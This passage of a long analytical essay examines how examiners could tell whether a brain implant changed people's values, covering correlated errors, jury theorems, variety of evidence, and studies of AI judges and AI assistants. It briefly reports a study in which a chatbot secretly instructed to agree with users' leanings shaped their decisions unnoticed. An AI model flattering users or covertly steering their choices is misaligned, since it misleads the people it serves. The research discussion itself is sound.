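Checks can be badly misleading when their errors are linked, as a made-up example shows. A thousand people have the implant, and an examiner gives each of them three yes/no checks for whether their values have changed. All three checks come out positive for 365 people and negative for another 365, and each of the six mixed patterns turns up 45 times. These are the numbers to expect if half the people have changed, each check is right 90% of the time, and the checks err independently. They are also the numbers to expect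 if nobody has changed and all three checks are responding to something else that is true of half the group, such as a new and unfamiliar way of talking. Adding more checks doesn't help if their errors can be linked in any way, because ten checks supply only 1,023 numbers to determine 2,047 unknowns.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* mentions two common causes of linked errors in medical tests: the tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or they may all do worse on mild cases. The second would probably affect checks on values even if they had nothing else in common, because all of them would tend to miss a small change. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study models that allow for links between tests, with starting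 assumptions that pull the links towards zero. Those assumptions seem sensible when most tests are unrelated, but they would be strange for ten reports from people with the same device in their heads.

Even Hui and Walter's own example may not fit the independence assumption. They say the assumption is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and the Tine are both skin tests, and an infected person whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both. The estimates were still good, but Hui and Walter knew that only because of the laboratory cultures, which were a kind of ground truth.

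### Swapping the labels

Even with independent errors and enough data, the equations have two solutions. In the tuberculosis problem, the second solution is the original with "infected" and "healthy" swapped, and it fits the data exactly as well. Under it, 97% of the people in the school district were infected, compared with only 28% of those in the sanatorium study, and the Mantoux test was positive for 97% of healthy people and negative for 99% of infected people.

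Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, which is reasonable because doctors already had good reason to think the Mantoux test worked. Checks on an augmented person's values have no such track record, and some could easily be worse than chance. If the implant dulls discomfort, for example, a check based on untroubled endorsement will pass people the implant has changed more often than people it hasn't. The project is meant to test whether the checks beat chance, so we can't assume at the start that they do.

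### Telling wants from mistakes

Instead of using questionnaires, an examiner could try to infer the engineer's preferences from everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that her behaviour alone can't determine what she wants. They describe a person as having a reward function, which gives a number to how much she wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. Their result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any examiner will ever know.

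An observer can't work out a person's preferences from her behaviour alone, because every reward function fits it. Even one chosen at random fits if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and simply produces her actual behaviour. Preferring simpler accounts is the usual way to rule out silly ones like this, but it doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the account, and show that some of the silliest accounts are among the simplest. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave like this. Another is that all she wants is to do exactly what she is doing. A third reverses the sensible account, so that she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and pursues it as badly as possible. This is about as simple as the sensible account, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell a preference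 from its reverse.

They argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complicated than the silly ones because it has to specify her biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant large number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is a single character long. I doubt either point does much to solve the problem, because inventing that language would require already knowing the sensible account.

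The engineer's new view about welfare therefore has at least two possible explanations. She may now want welfare above all and reason well about it, or she may want what she always wanted but have a new systematic error that leads her to argue for welfare. People assume that an ordinary friend thinks in much the same way from year to year, so they take a big change in what she says as a sign that what she wants or knows has changed. They can't assume this about the engineer, because the implant's whole purpose is to change how she thinks.

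Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what a person wants. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of them, because they guess one another's wants all the time and often agree. One such assumption is that the engineer's word can be taken at face value. Another is that she makes the mistakes people usually make, which was reasonable before her operation but is doubtful now.

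In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider someone who changes a person's behaviour by force, for example through brain surgery. Afterwards, the person's behaviour could mean that she has new wants, or that she still has her old wants and something is overriding them. They define overriding as putting her in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward function badly. The definition is sensible, but an examiner can apply it only after working out her reward function.

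Another appendix suggests examining the internal steps that lead to a choice. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Both explanations lead to the same call, but someone who could read the steps behind it might be able to tell which is right. They would first have to know which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and labels on a diagram don't establish that.

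### How scientists validated thermometers

Thermometers work even though scientists once had no independent temperature to check them against, so the argument above might seem to prove too much. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and it is the best reason to think people can manage without ground truth.

NYU's lecture slides on the book *Inventing Temperature* explain that people infer temperature from the height of a column of liquid, using a law that connects the two, but they can't test that law without already knowing the temperature. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury read 50, the alcohol read 44 and the water 26.

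In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a more modest test. He reasoned that good thermometers of the same type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made of a different kind of glass, read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct.

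Regnault's test, which checks whether thermometers of the same type agree, could be adapted to rule out an implant. If small differences in how surgeons fitted the implant sent people's values in different directions, nobody should rely on what those people said. Passing would tell us less, because an implant that added 20 points to everyone's answers would pass as easily as one that added nothing, just as air thermometers would still agree if air expanded unevenly in all of them. The test is also harder to set up with people. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath and expect the same reading, but two people can disagree about welfare without anything being wrong with either of them. The nearest equivalent is to ask one person the same question in several ways, and she may have no single answer to some questions.

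Starting with preferences that almost everyone has, such as wanting to avoid pain, could falsely reassure an examiner about the engineer's other preferences. The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agreed perfectly at their fixed points of 0 and 100 degrees but differed by as much as 24 degrees in between. Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed at 100 degrees and drifted apart as the temperature rose. A check that works on people of ordinary ability could likewise become less reliable as the augmentation gets stronger, which is when the project needs it most.

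Scientists had better evidence for a measurement when instruments that worked on different principles agreed. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into a voltage. All the instruments gave about −40 degrees. Any of them could have been wrong, but probably not all for the same reason. The same reasoning applies, at least partly, to values. If people augmented by gene editing, by implants and by software all moved towards valuing welfare, a side effect of one method would not explain the shift. A shared training programme still might, and so might an effect that any large increase in intelligence has on people's values.

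Chang's broader idea is that scientists can start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. He calls this epistemic iteration. People began with their own sense of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly matched it, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to overrule their senses. A project could likewise start with what people who know the engineer well think she cares about, and revise those judgements as other evidence came in. But scientists could always remeasure the melting point of ice, which doesn't depend on what they believe. The engineer is both the instrument and the thing being measured, and nobody can go back to examine her as she was before the operation.

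It is also unclear what makes one standard better than another. Iteration can settle on a wrong answer or never settle, and according to NYU, Chang thinks that closeness to the truth can't be the working criterion because nobody can observe it. Scientists judge progress by criteria such as consistency, simplicity and the ability to explain more. These criteria worked well in thermometry, but they could be misleading for values, because an engineer who had lost some of her concerns would be more consistent and simpler to describe.

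Thermometry may be a useful guide to how much precision to ask for. Sherry (2011) argues in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* that it is a better model than formal measurement theory for thinking about whether mental attributes are quantities. Thermoscopes, which came before thermometers, showed only that one thing was hotter than another. Similarly, it would be useful for a project to know that the engineer has moved towards welfare, and that neither a new fact nor a better argument explains the move. The project doesn't need to know that she moved from 50 to 70. Even this less precise finding requires a comparison with something the implant hasn't affected.

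## Why agreement among people with the same augmentation is weak evidence

The engineer and the nine colleagues who agree with her are all very able, and their agreement would be strong evidence if they didn't all have the same implant.

Suppose an examiner asks each of the ten people, "Before your operation, would you have accepted the argument for putting welfare first if you had been able to follow it?" If the true answer is yes, better reasoning could have led them to their new view, but if it is no, something else must have. Suppose also that the ten had similar values before their operations, so the same answer is right for all of them.

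### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a large group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it as being about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so finding out that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

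Voting in secret doesn't make votes independent. It stops voters from influencing one another, but the same lying witness may have misled them all, or the same hot room may have made them all careless. In either case, if one voter made a mistake, others probably made it too.

Theorists can partly restore independence by looking only at cases with the same common causes, such as all the trials with a convincing liar. Within that set, knowing that one juror is wrong may not help you predict whether the next one is. But jurors who are usually right across all trials are probably usually wrong in these ones, so the competence condition fails. Real decisions rarely satisfy both conditions.

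Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and goes no higher. If the law demands more certainty than that, no jury is large enough to provide it. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a larger jury will interpret the hair more reliably and so will be more likely to convict. They also give a simple way to notice that jurors' votes aren't independent. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and ten jurors had just voted to acquit, you would expect the eleventh to acquit too, although Condorcet's condition implies that the first ten votes give no information about the next one.

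The ten colleagues are in much the same position as that jury. Each answers the examiner's question by consulting her own reactions, and the same kind of device has acted on everyone's. If there is an 85% chance that those reactions are still a fair guide, a majority of a thousand implanted people will be right about 85% of the time, and so will a majority of a million.

The theorem also requires the question to have a right answer, a premise the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as controversial. The examiner's question about the past seems to be a question of fact, but "Does welfare matter more than control?" may not be. If it isn't, the theorem doesn't apply, however independent the voters are.

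### The effective number of reports

When people answer on a scale, it is easy to calculate how much information they lose by sharing errors. Let n people each report a number. Let every error have the same variance s² (its average squared size), and let any two people's errors have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

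variance of the average = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors were independent, m people would give an average with variance s² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reports:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twelve people whose errors correlate at 0.4 count as about 2.2 independent people (12 / 5.4). A hundred would count as 2.46, and no number of people can count as more than 2.5 (1 / 0.4). Even a correlation of 0.1 limits a group of any size to the equivalent of ten independent people.

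Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that when sources are dependent, the value of each added one can fall very quickly. At a correlation of 0.4, going from four implanted people to twelve raises the effective number of independent sources only from 1.8 to 2.2. The extra eight people may do a lot of research, but they add little as a check on one another.

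In the formula, r is the correlation between people's errors, not between their answers. People who are all correct also give similar answers, and that similarity is no reason to discount their agreement. To measure r, researchers need to know the correct answers, which they have for factual questions but not for the engineer's values.

The formula can also obscure a rare but large shared error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the implant shifts everyone by 20 points, and individual noise is typically 10 points. The correlation is then only about 0.04, and ten people count as more than seven independent ones. But if the shift does happen, the same 20-point error affects all ten, and having more people does not reduce it.

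### When another yes lowers confidence

A small chance of a total failure matters most when everybody agrees. Go back to the yes/no question, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the implant makes everyone who has it say yes, whatever the truth. Otherwise, each person answers independently and is right 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting these answers if the truth is yes, divided by their probability if the truth is no. The examiner multiplies her odds by it. For k people who all say yes, it is:

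(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9^k) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1^k)

| Yeses in a row | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if no shared fault were possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 81 |
| 5 | 6.3 | about 59,000 |
| 10 | 4.1 | about 3.5 billion |
| 20 | 2.1 | about 12 quintillion |

An examiner who started at 50% confidence would be 83% confident after one person said yes, 88% after two did, and 81% after ten did, so ten unanimous answers would leave her slightly less confident than one.

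Ten people who are each independently right 90% of the time will all be right only about 35% of the time. A faulty implant, by contrast, makes all ten agree every time, so ten yeses raise the probability of a fault from 10% to about 39%.

In this model, the ratio falls towards one, where the answers aren't evidence either way, but agreement never becomes evidence for "no". Even if a working implant makes people infallible, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the chance of a shared fault, so the limit here is 10. An examiner who wants a ratio of 100 from people with a single type of device has to know that the chance of a shared fault is at most 1%, and polling those people can't establish that.

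One dissenter changes the result a lot. If nine people say yes and one says no, the ratio is about 43 million, because the fault would have made all ten say yes. That figure assumes the fault has no exceptions, which is hard to believe. If a faulty implant made each person say yes 95% of the time, nine yeses and one no would give a ratio of about 12, and ten yeses would give about 6. Some dissent is therefore only mildly reassuring, and a project could easily supply a dissenter if it knew its examiners liked to see one.

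In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed the same effect in police line-ups. Based on an eyewitness experiment, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks unlike the others, and that 90% of witnesses to a biased line-up pick the suspect, guilty or not. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then starts at 50%, peaks after three unanimous witnesses, and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

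Gunn and colleagues connect this to the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court whose 23 judges acquitted any defendant they unanimously voted to condemn to death. The Talmud's explanation is that the court had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The researchers think the rule also makes statistical sense, though they admit the exact curve depends on guesses about how often trials were biased and how strongly.

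Their paper also includes a more hopeful case, in which a biased test still responds a little to the truth. Confidence falls at first but rises again once enough results have come in. An implant that weakened people's judgement without overriding it might act like such a test. The examiner would need many reports and a fair idea of how much the answers still depended on the truth.

### Colleagues who used to disagree

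Witnesses to a robbery should agree because they all saw the same robber, but people can hold different values without any of them being mistaken. If the ten colleagues did not start out alike, one may have cared more about liberty and another more about suffering. If they disagreed before their operations and agree now, something removed the difference. An implant could do this by giving them all the same new concern or taking away the same old one. Their agreement may therefore be a sign that the implants changed their values.

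A better check is to compare each person's answers from before and after the augmentation and see whether the differences between people remain. Suppose three colleagues originally rated themselves 30, 50 and 80 on how readily they would trade control for welfare. Afterwards, they might be at 50, 70 and 100, or at 70, 73 and 77. The average is about 73 either way. But in the second case, the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 50 points to 7, so a person's answer now depends very little on what she preferred before.

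Some shrinkage is normal, because an extreme score is often partly due to chance and the same person's next score tends to be closer to the middle. Asking unaugmented colleagues the same questions twice, at the same interval, would show how much shrinkage to expect. But the check can't detect an influence that shifted everyone's score by 20 points, which would produce 50, 70 and 100 and leave the differences between people unchanged.

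Defenders of augmentation can reply that better reasoning also makes people agree. People who deliberate together share information and arguments, so they base their judgements on more of the same sources. Some of the colleagues' old disagreement was surely about facts. If one of them valued control mainly because she believed that people who run their own lives live longer, and another cared less about control because she doubted this, good data could lead them to agree without changing what either ultimately cares about.

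A formal argument in Wright's *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) supports this reply. Experts whose judgements are linked agree more often than unlinked ones, but you can't tell from the link alone whether the extra agreement comes when they are right or when they are wrong. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén had offered a proof that a consensus is more reliable when the experts are more independent. Wright shows that the proof assumes linked experts are no more likely than others to agree on a truth, so any extra agreement must be on falsehoods. Dellsén's conclusion can't be proved without some account of how the group reasons.

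Agreement among people with the same implant doesn't by itself show that the implant changed their preferences directly, because better reasoning could also make them agree. But the two explanations predict different patterns. Better reasoning should bring people together most on questions that depend on facts or long chains of inference, and much less on how much time they like to spend alone or how loyal they feel to old friends. It should also produce arguments that persuade at least some unaugmented people. If ten colleagues with the same implant have come to want the same amount of solitude, better reasoning is a poor explanation. Someone who thinks that every moral question has an answer that any sufficiently good reasoner would find will expect more convergence and worry less about agreement on liberty and suffering, but even they would presumably be surprised by agreement about solitude.

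### The dispute about varied evidence

The obvious remedy is to consult people who were augmented in different ways. According to what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, evidence from more varied sources supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. The thesis has exceptions.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, trace the doubts about that thesis to a model that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2002 and 2003. In its simplest form, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a source has only a 10% chance of being reliable, and says yes one time in five if it is unreliable. Two yeses from that source have a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, while one yes from each of two such sources gives only 2.4. The repeated yes is stronger evidence because an unreliable source would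 probably not have said yes twice, so the examiner becomes more confident that this one is reliable.

Claveau (2013) replied in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* by treating unreliable sources as systematically biased. If a fifth of the unreliable sources always say yes and the rest always say no, a second yes from the same source adds nothing. The ratio stays at about 1.6, whereas a yes from each of two sources raises it to 2.4. An implant that alters everyone's reactions in the same direction is much more like a biased source than a random one, so the traditional advice still applies here. Claveau and Grenier prove that, with biased sources, two positive reports from fully independent sources always give more support than two from sources that share all their faults.

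But independence usually comes in degrees. Claveau's example is the physics experiments OPERA and ICARUS, which both gave evidence on whether neutrinos could travel faster than light. They had separate detectors but shared a beam, so a fault in the beam could have misled both teams. When sources are partly independent, making them slightly more independent can sometimes weaken the support their agreement provides, though in Claveau's model this happens only when the sources have less than about an 18% chance of being reliable.

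Claveau and Grenier found exceptions with much more reliable sources when the reports concern different predictions of the same hypothesis. In one example, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis makes two predictions. Each has a one-in-three chance of being true if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A yes about one prediction raises confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A yes from the same source about the other prediction then lowers it to 67%, because it is now more likely that the source always says yes than that two such improbable predictions are both true. An examiner could face the same problem with the engineer. It is encouraging if she reports one surprising sign that her old values have survived, but if she reports every surprising sign on the list, the examiner should start to wonder whether she would say yes regardless of the truth.

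Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise find that whether to repeat a test or vary it depends on how you expect the source to fail. In their model, a biased source can still respond to the truth, and repeating a test is sometimes better than varying it.

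Hudson (2026) goes further in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* and denies that agreement between different methods has any special value. Three people in the 16th century might all believe that the sun goes round the Earth, one because they trust the Church, another because they find Copernicus unconvincing, and a third because they have read Ptolemy and been persuaded. Their reasons are different, but their conclusion is still false. Similarly, ten witnesses might agree about a taxi's number plate and all be wrong, because they accurately read a trick plate that displays false characters.

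Hudson would rather use different methods to learn different things and see whether the results fit together. Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter were stronger evidence against the Earth-centred view than another poll of its believers could have been for it. For the engineer, this would mean finding out how she votes in her own town's ballots, whether she still minds being overruled, and which old friends she now finds unreasonable.

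That advice is sensible, and the trick plate is a good picture of what an implant might do. But Hudson's examples show only that agreement can mislead, not that it is worthless. Looking up the taxi in the company's records might well expose the trick, and that is variety of evidence too. A coherent picture can also fail for the same reason as a unanimous vote, since an implant could change her voting, resentments and friendships together.

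### Causes of shared error, and what varying them would buy

In the yes/no example, ten yeses from people with one device gave a likelihood ratio of about 4. If five people had each of two devices, and each device had an independent 10% chance of a fault, the ratio would be about 40. With two people on each of five such devices, it would be about 25,000. But if there were also a 2% chance of a fault common to all five devices, the ratio would drop to about 20.

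Faults like that are easy to overlook. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and still lack the statistical independence that an argument from agreement needs. For example, two companies could build quite different implants but put them in the same part of the brain because their engineers had read the same papers.

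The colleagues share more than the device. Suppose, for illustration, that their errors correlate at 0.4, of which the device contributes 0.20, training 0.10, selection 0.06 and the surgeons 0.04. The table gives the effective number for twelve people if the project varied one cause so that no two people shared it.

| Cause | How it could push everyone the same way | Effective number if only this varied |
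|---|---|---|
| Nothing varied | | 2.2 |
| Device | It dulls the same feeling in everyone | 3.8 |
| Training | One course teaches everyone the same arguments and examples | 2.8 |
| Selection | The project chose people who were keen on the operation and want it to have gone well | 2.5 |
| Surgeons | One team places the electrodes slightly off target, always in the same direction | 2.4 |

Varying only one cause raises the effective number less than one might hope, because the other causes still limit it. Varying both device and training would raise it to 5.7, and varying all four causes would raise it to the full twelve. Using twelve different devices is also unrealistic. Four devices, with three people on each, would raise the effective number only to 3.3.

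Changing surgeons is fairly easy but, on these figures, would make agreement only slightly stronger evidence. Any change to how volunteers are selected, such as including some people who doubted the project, has to be made before anyone has an operation. The device is probably the most valuable thing to vary and the hardest, since some volunteers would have to accept a model that the project team thinks is worse.

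The table can't account for conversation among augmented people. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) explain in *The problem of dependency* that shared evidence, a shared background and conferring can all produce the same correlation but have different effects. The standard Bayesian tools work well for a few separate sources but fail when the sources form even a small social network. Once the ten colleagues have had lunch together for a year, nobody can calculate how strong the evidence from their agreement is.

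Conversation is also the easiest cause to control, as long as the project does it from the start. Each person can write down her answers and seal them before discussing the question with the others. Keeping the colleagues apart permanently would be a mistake, because a group catches errors when its members criticise a claim from different points of view, which is Wright's main reason for valuing independence. After the first answers are sealed, the project could let people argue and then collect answers again. Comparing the two sets would show how far the discussion had moved people, and in whose direction.

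Even if the project uses many different devices, courses and surgeons, everyone in the group will still have become much cleverer, and they will share any effect this has on their values.

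## Experiments on groups that share one tool or method

The value of the ten colleagues' agreement depends on how strongly their errors correlate, and researchers can measure that only on tasks with known right answers. The best-known measurement comes from software, where engineers hoped to make programs for aircraft and reactors safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority's output whenever the versions disagreed. The safety calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently.

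### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against a program they had good reason to trust.

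Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, including two tests on which eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 tests with multiple failures.

Many of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact mathematics but not once a computer has rounded the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half the faults affected more than one program. Recruiting students from two universities didn't help, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared at both.

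These students shared no device that could have misled them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing may catch one person's unusual mistake more easily than a misunderstanding many people share. If so, a question about values that is easy to misunderstand could mislead all ten of the engineer's colleagues even if their implants worked perfectly.

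*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to supporters of the voting method who had criticised the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems as the programmers, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Forty-eight of their programs passed the entry tests. If these programs had failed independently, more than one would have been expected to fail on about 115 tests. More than one failed on 429 tests, although the programs came from many different models and were written in three programming languages.

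Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131. More than half of the 387 came from one bad program, which the other two could usually outvote. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed at all. The rest failed about 416 tests on average, and never more than 419, because at least two of their programs had the same fault. So voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of the shared ones.

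### Nine AI judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same thing in AI models that judge text. The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, contradicted it, or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

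Across 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli simulated judges who made the same kinds of errors just as often, but independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others, but these differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap.

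All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were right. They were all wrong on the other 29 pairs, which would hardly ever happen if the judges were independent. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

Kohli found much the same on three other sets of questions:

| Task | Effective votes from nine AI judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes from ten simulated people |
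|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 4.78 |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 4.03 |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | not calculated |

More complex ways of counting the votes made little difference. Dawid and Skene's method, which gives more weight to judges who usually agree with the others, did slightly worse than a simple majority on the first set (70.7%) and slightly better on the explanations (89.5%). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

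Some of these "errors" are debatable, because on 22 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong in the first set, fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 judges on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

The last column of the table seems to show that people's errors are much more independent than AI models' errors, and Kohli reads it that way, but the comparison can't reveal errors that most people share. For each question, Kohli simulated a panel of people by drawing ten answers at random from the same 100 that had defined the right answer. If most people make the same mistake about a question, this procedure treats their mistake as correct and counts the few who avoided it as wrong. Because the answers were drawn separately for each question, the panels also can't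 show one person's habits across questions. An alignment project would have the same problem if it took the majority view of unaugmented people as the right answer, because augmented people who had noticed a common human mistake would all appear to share an error.

### Abler models, more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers far more models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed a little more when wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

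Random picking is a lenient comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people with nothing in common would tend to choose the same ones. Accurate models may also agree more when wrong because the questions they still miss are the trickiest or have a mistaken answer key. Whatever the cause, a vote among such models adds little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

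Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found a similar pattern when AI models had to work out hidden facts about their teammates. Moving from a weaker model to a much stronger one cut the error rate from 32% to 11%, but the chance that three observers running the same model would all misread a teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15%. Human judges showed a milder form of the same pattern.

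This result is worrying for the proposal because augmentation is supposed to make people more capable. The engineer and her colleagues might make far fewer mistakes than before but still have most of the remaining ones in common. This is a guess based on machines, whose errors may overlap because companies train them on largely the same text.

### People who share an AI assistant

Users of the same AI assistant are the nearest existing case of several people sharing one augmentation. Most experiments on them measure how alike their writing becomes. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results from 1,017 participants and found that the ideas of people working with AI were less varied by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The effect is large, but it comes from a small number of studies. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which *What Is the Role for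 Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarises, readers found individual stories more creative when the writers had story ideas from an AI, but the stories were also more like one another. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a study in which style converged too, as AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

A likely reason is that an assistant changes how people come up with ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant searched their own memories less and spent more of their effort judging and developing its suggestions. If many people start from the same suggestions, their essays will have more in common even if each person thinks carefully.

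The effect can be small. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed short essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one AI assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. They used software to extract each essay's main points and score how similar different people's points were. The average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but there was weaker evidence of a difference between one assistant and two (p = 0.065).

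Similar essays aren't necessarily wrong, and a person can write something without coming to value it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied decisions, which are closer to the engineer's case. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing.

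Without the chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The narrowing was about as large for questions of preference as for questions with a right answer. On the questions with a right answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate, so some of the convergence there was probably towards the truth. On the questions of preference, nobody can say whether people moved closer to what they really wanted or closer to the chatbot's view. They became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, but their confidence doesn't show which way they moved.

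Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to support whatever the person was leaning towards, and the convergence almost disappeared. Participants didn't know which version they had. An implant's settings could likewise determine how much its users converge without them noticing.

Sharing a tool can also spread plain mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. When accuracy didn't affect their pay, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying for accuracy partly corrected this.

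It is less clear whether AI models' errors have spread to people outside the laboratory. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three companies' models made strongly correlated errors (0.77) on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since everyone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads is off by the same amount. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters moved towards the models' answers, but no more than Spiro would expect from both groups moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it would probably have missed a modest influence.

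### Borrowing these figures for values

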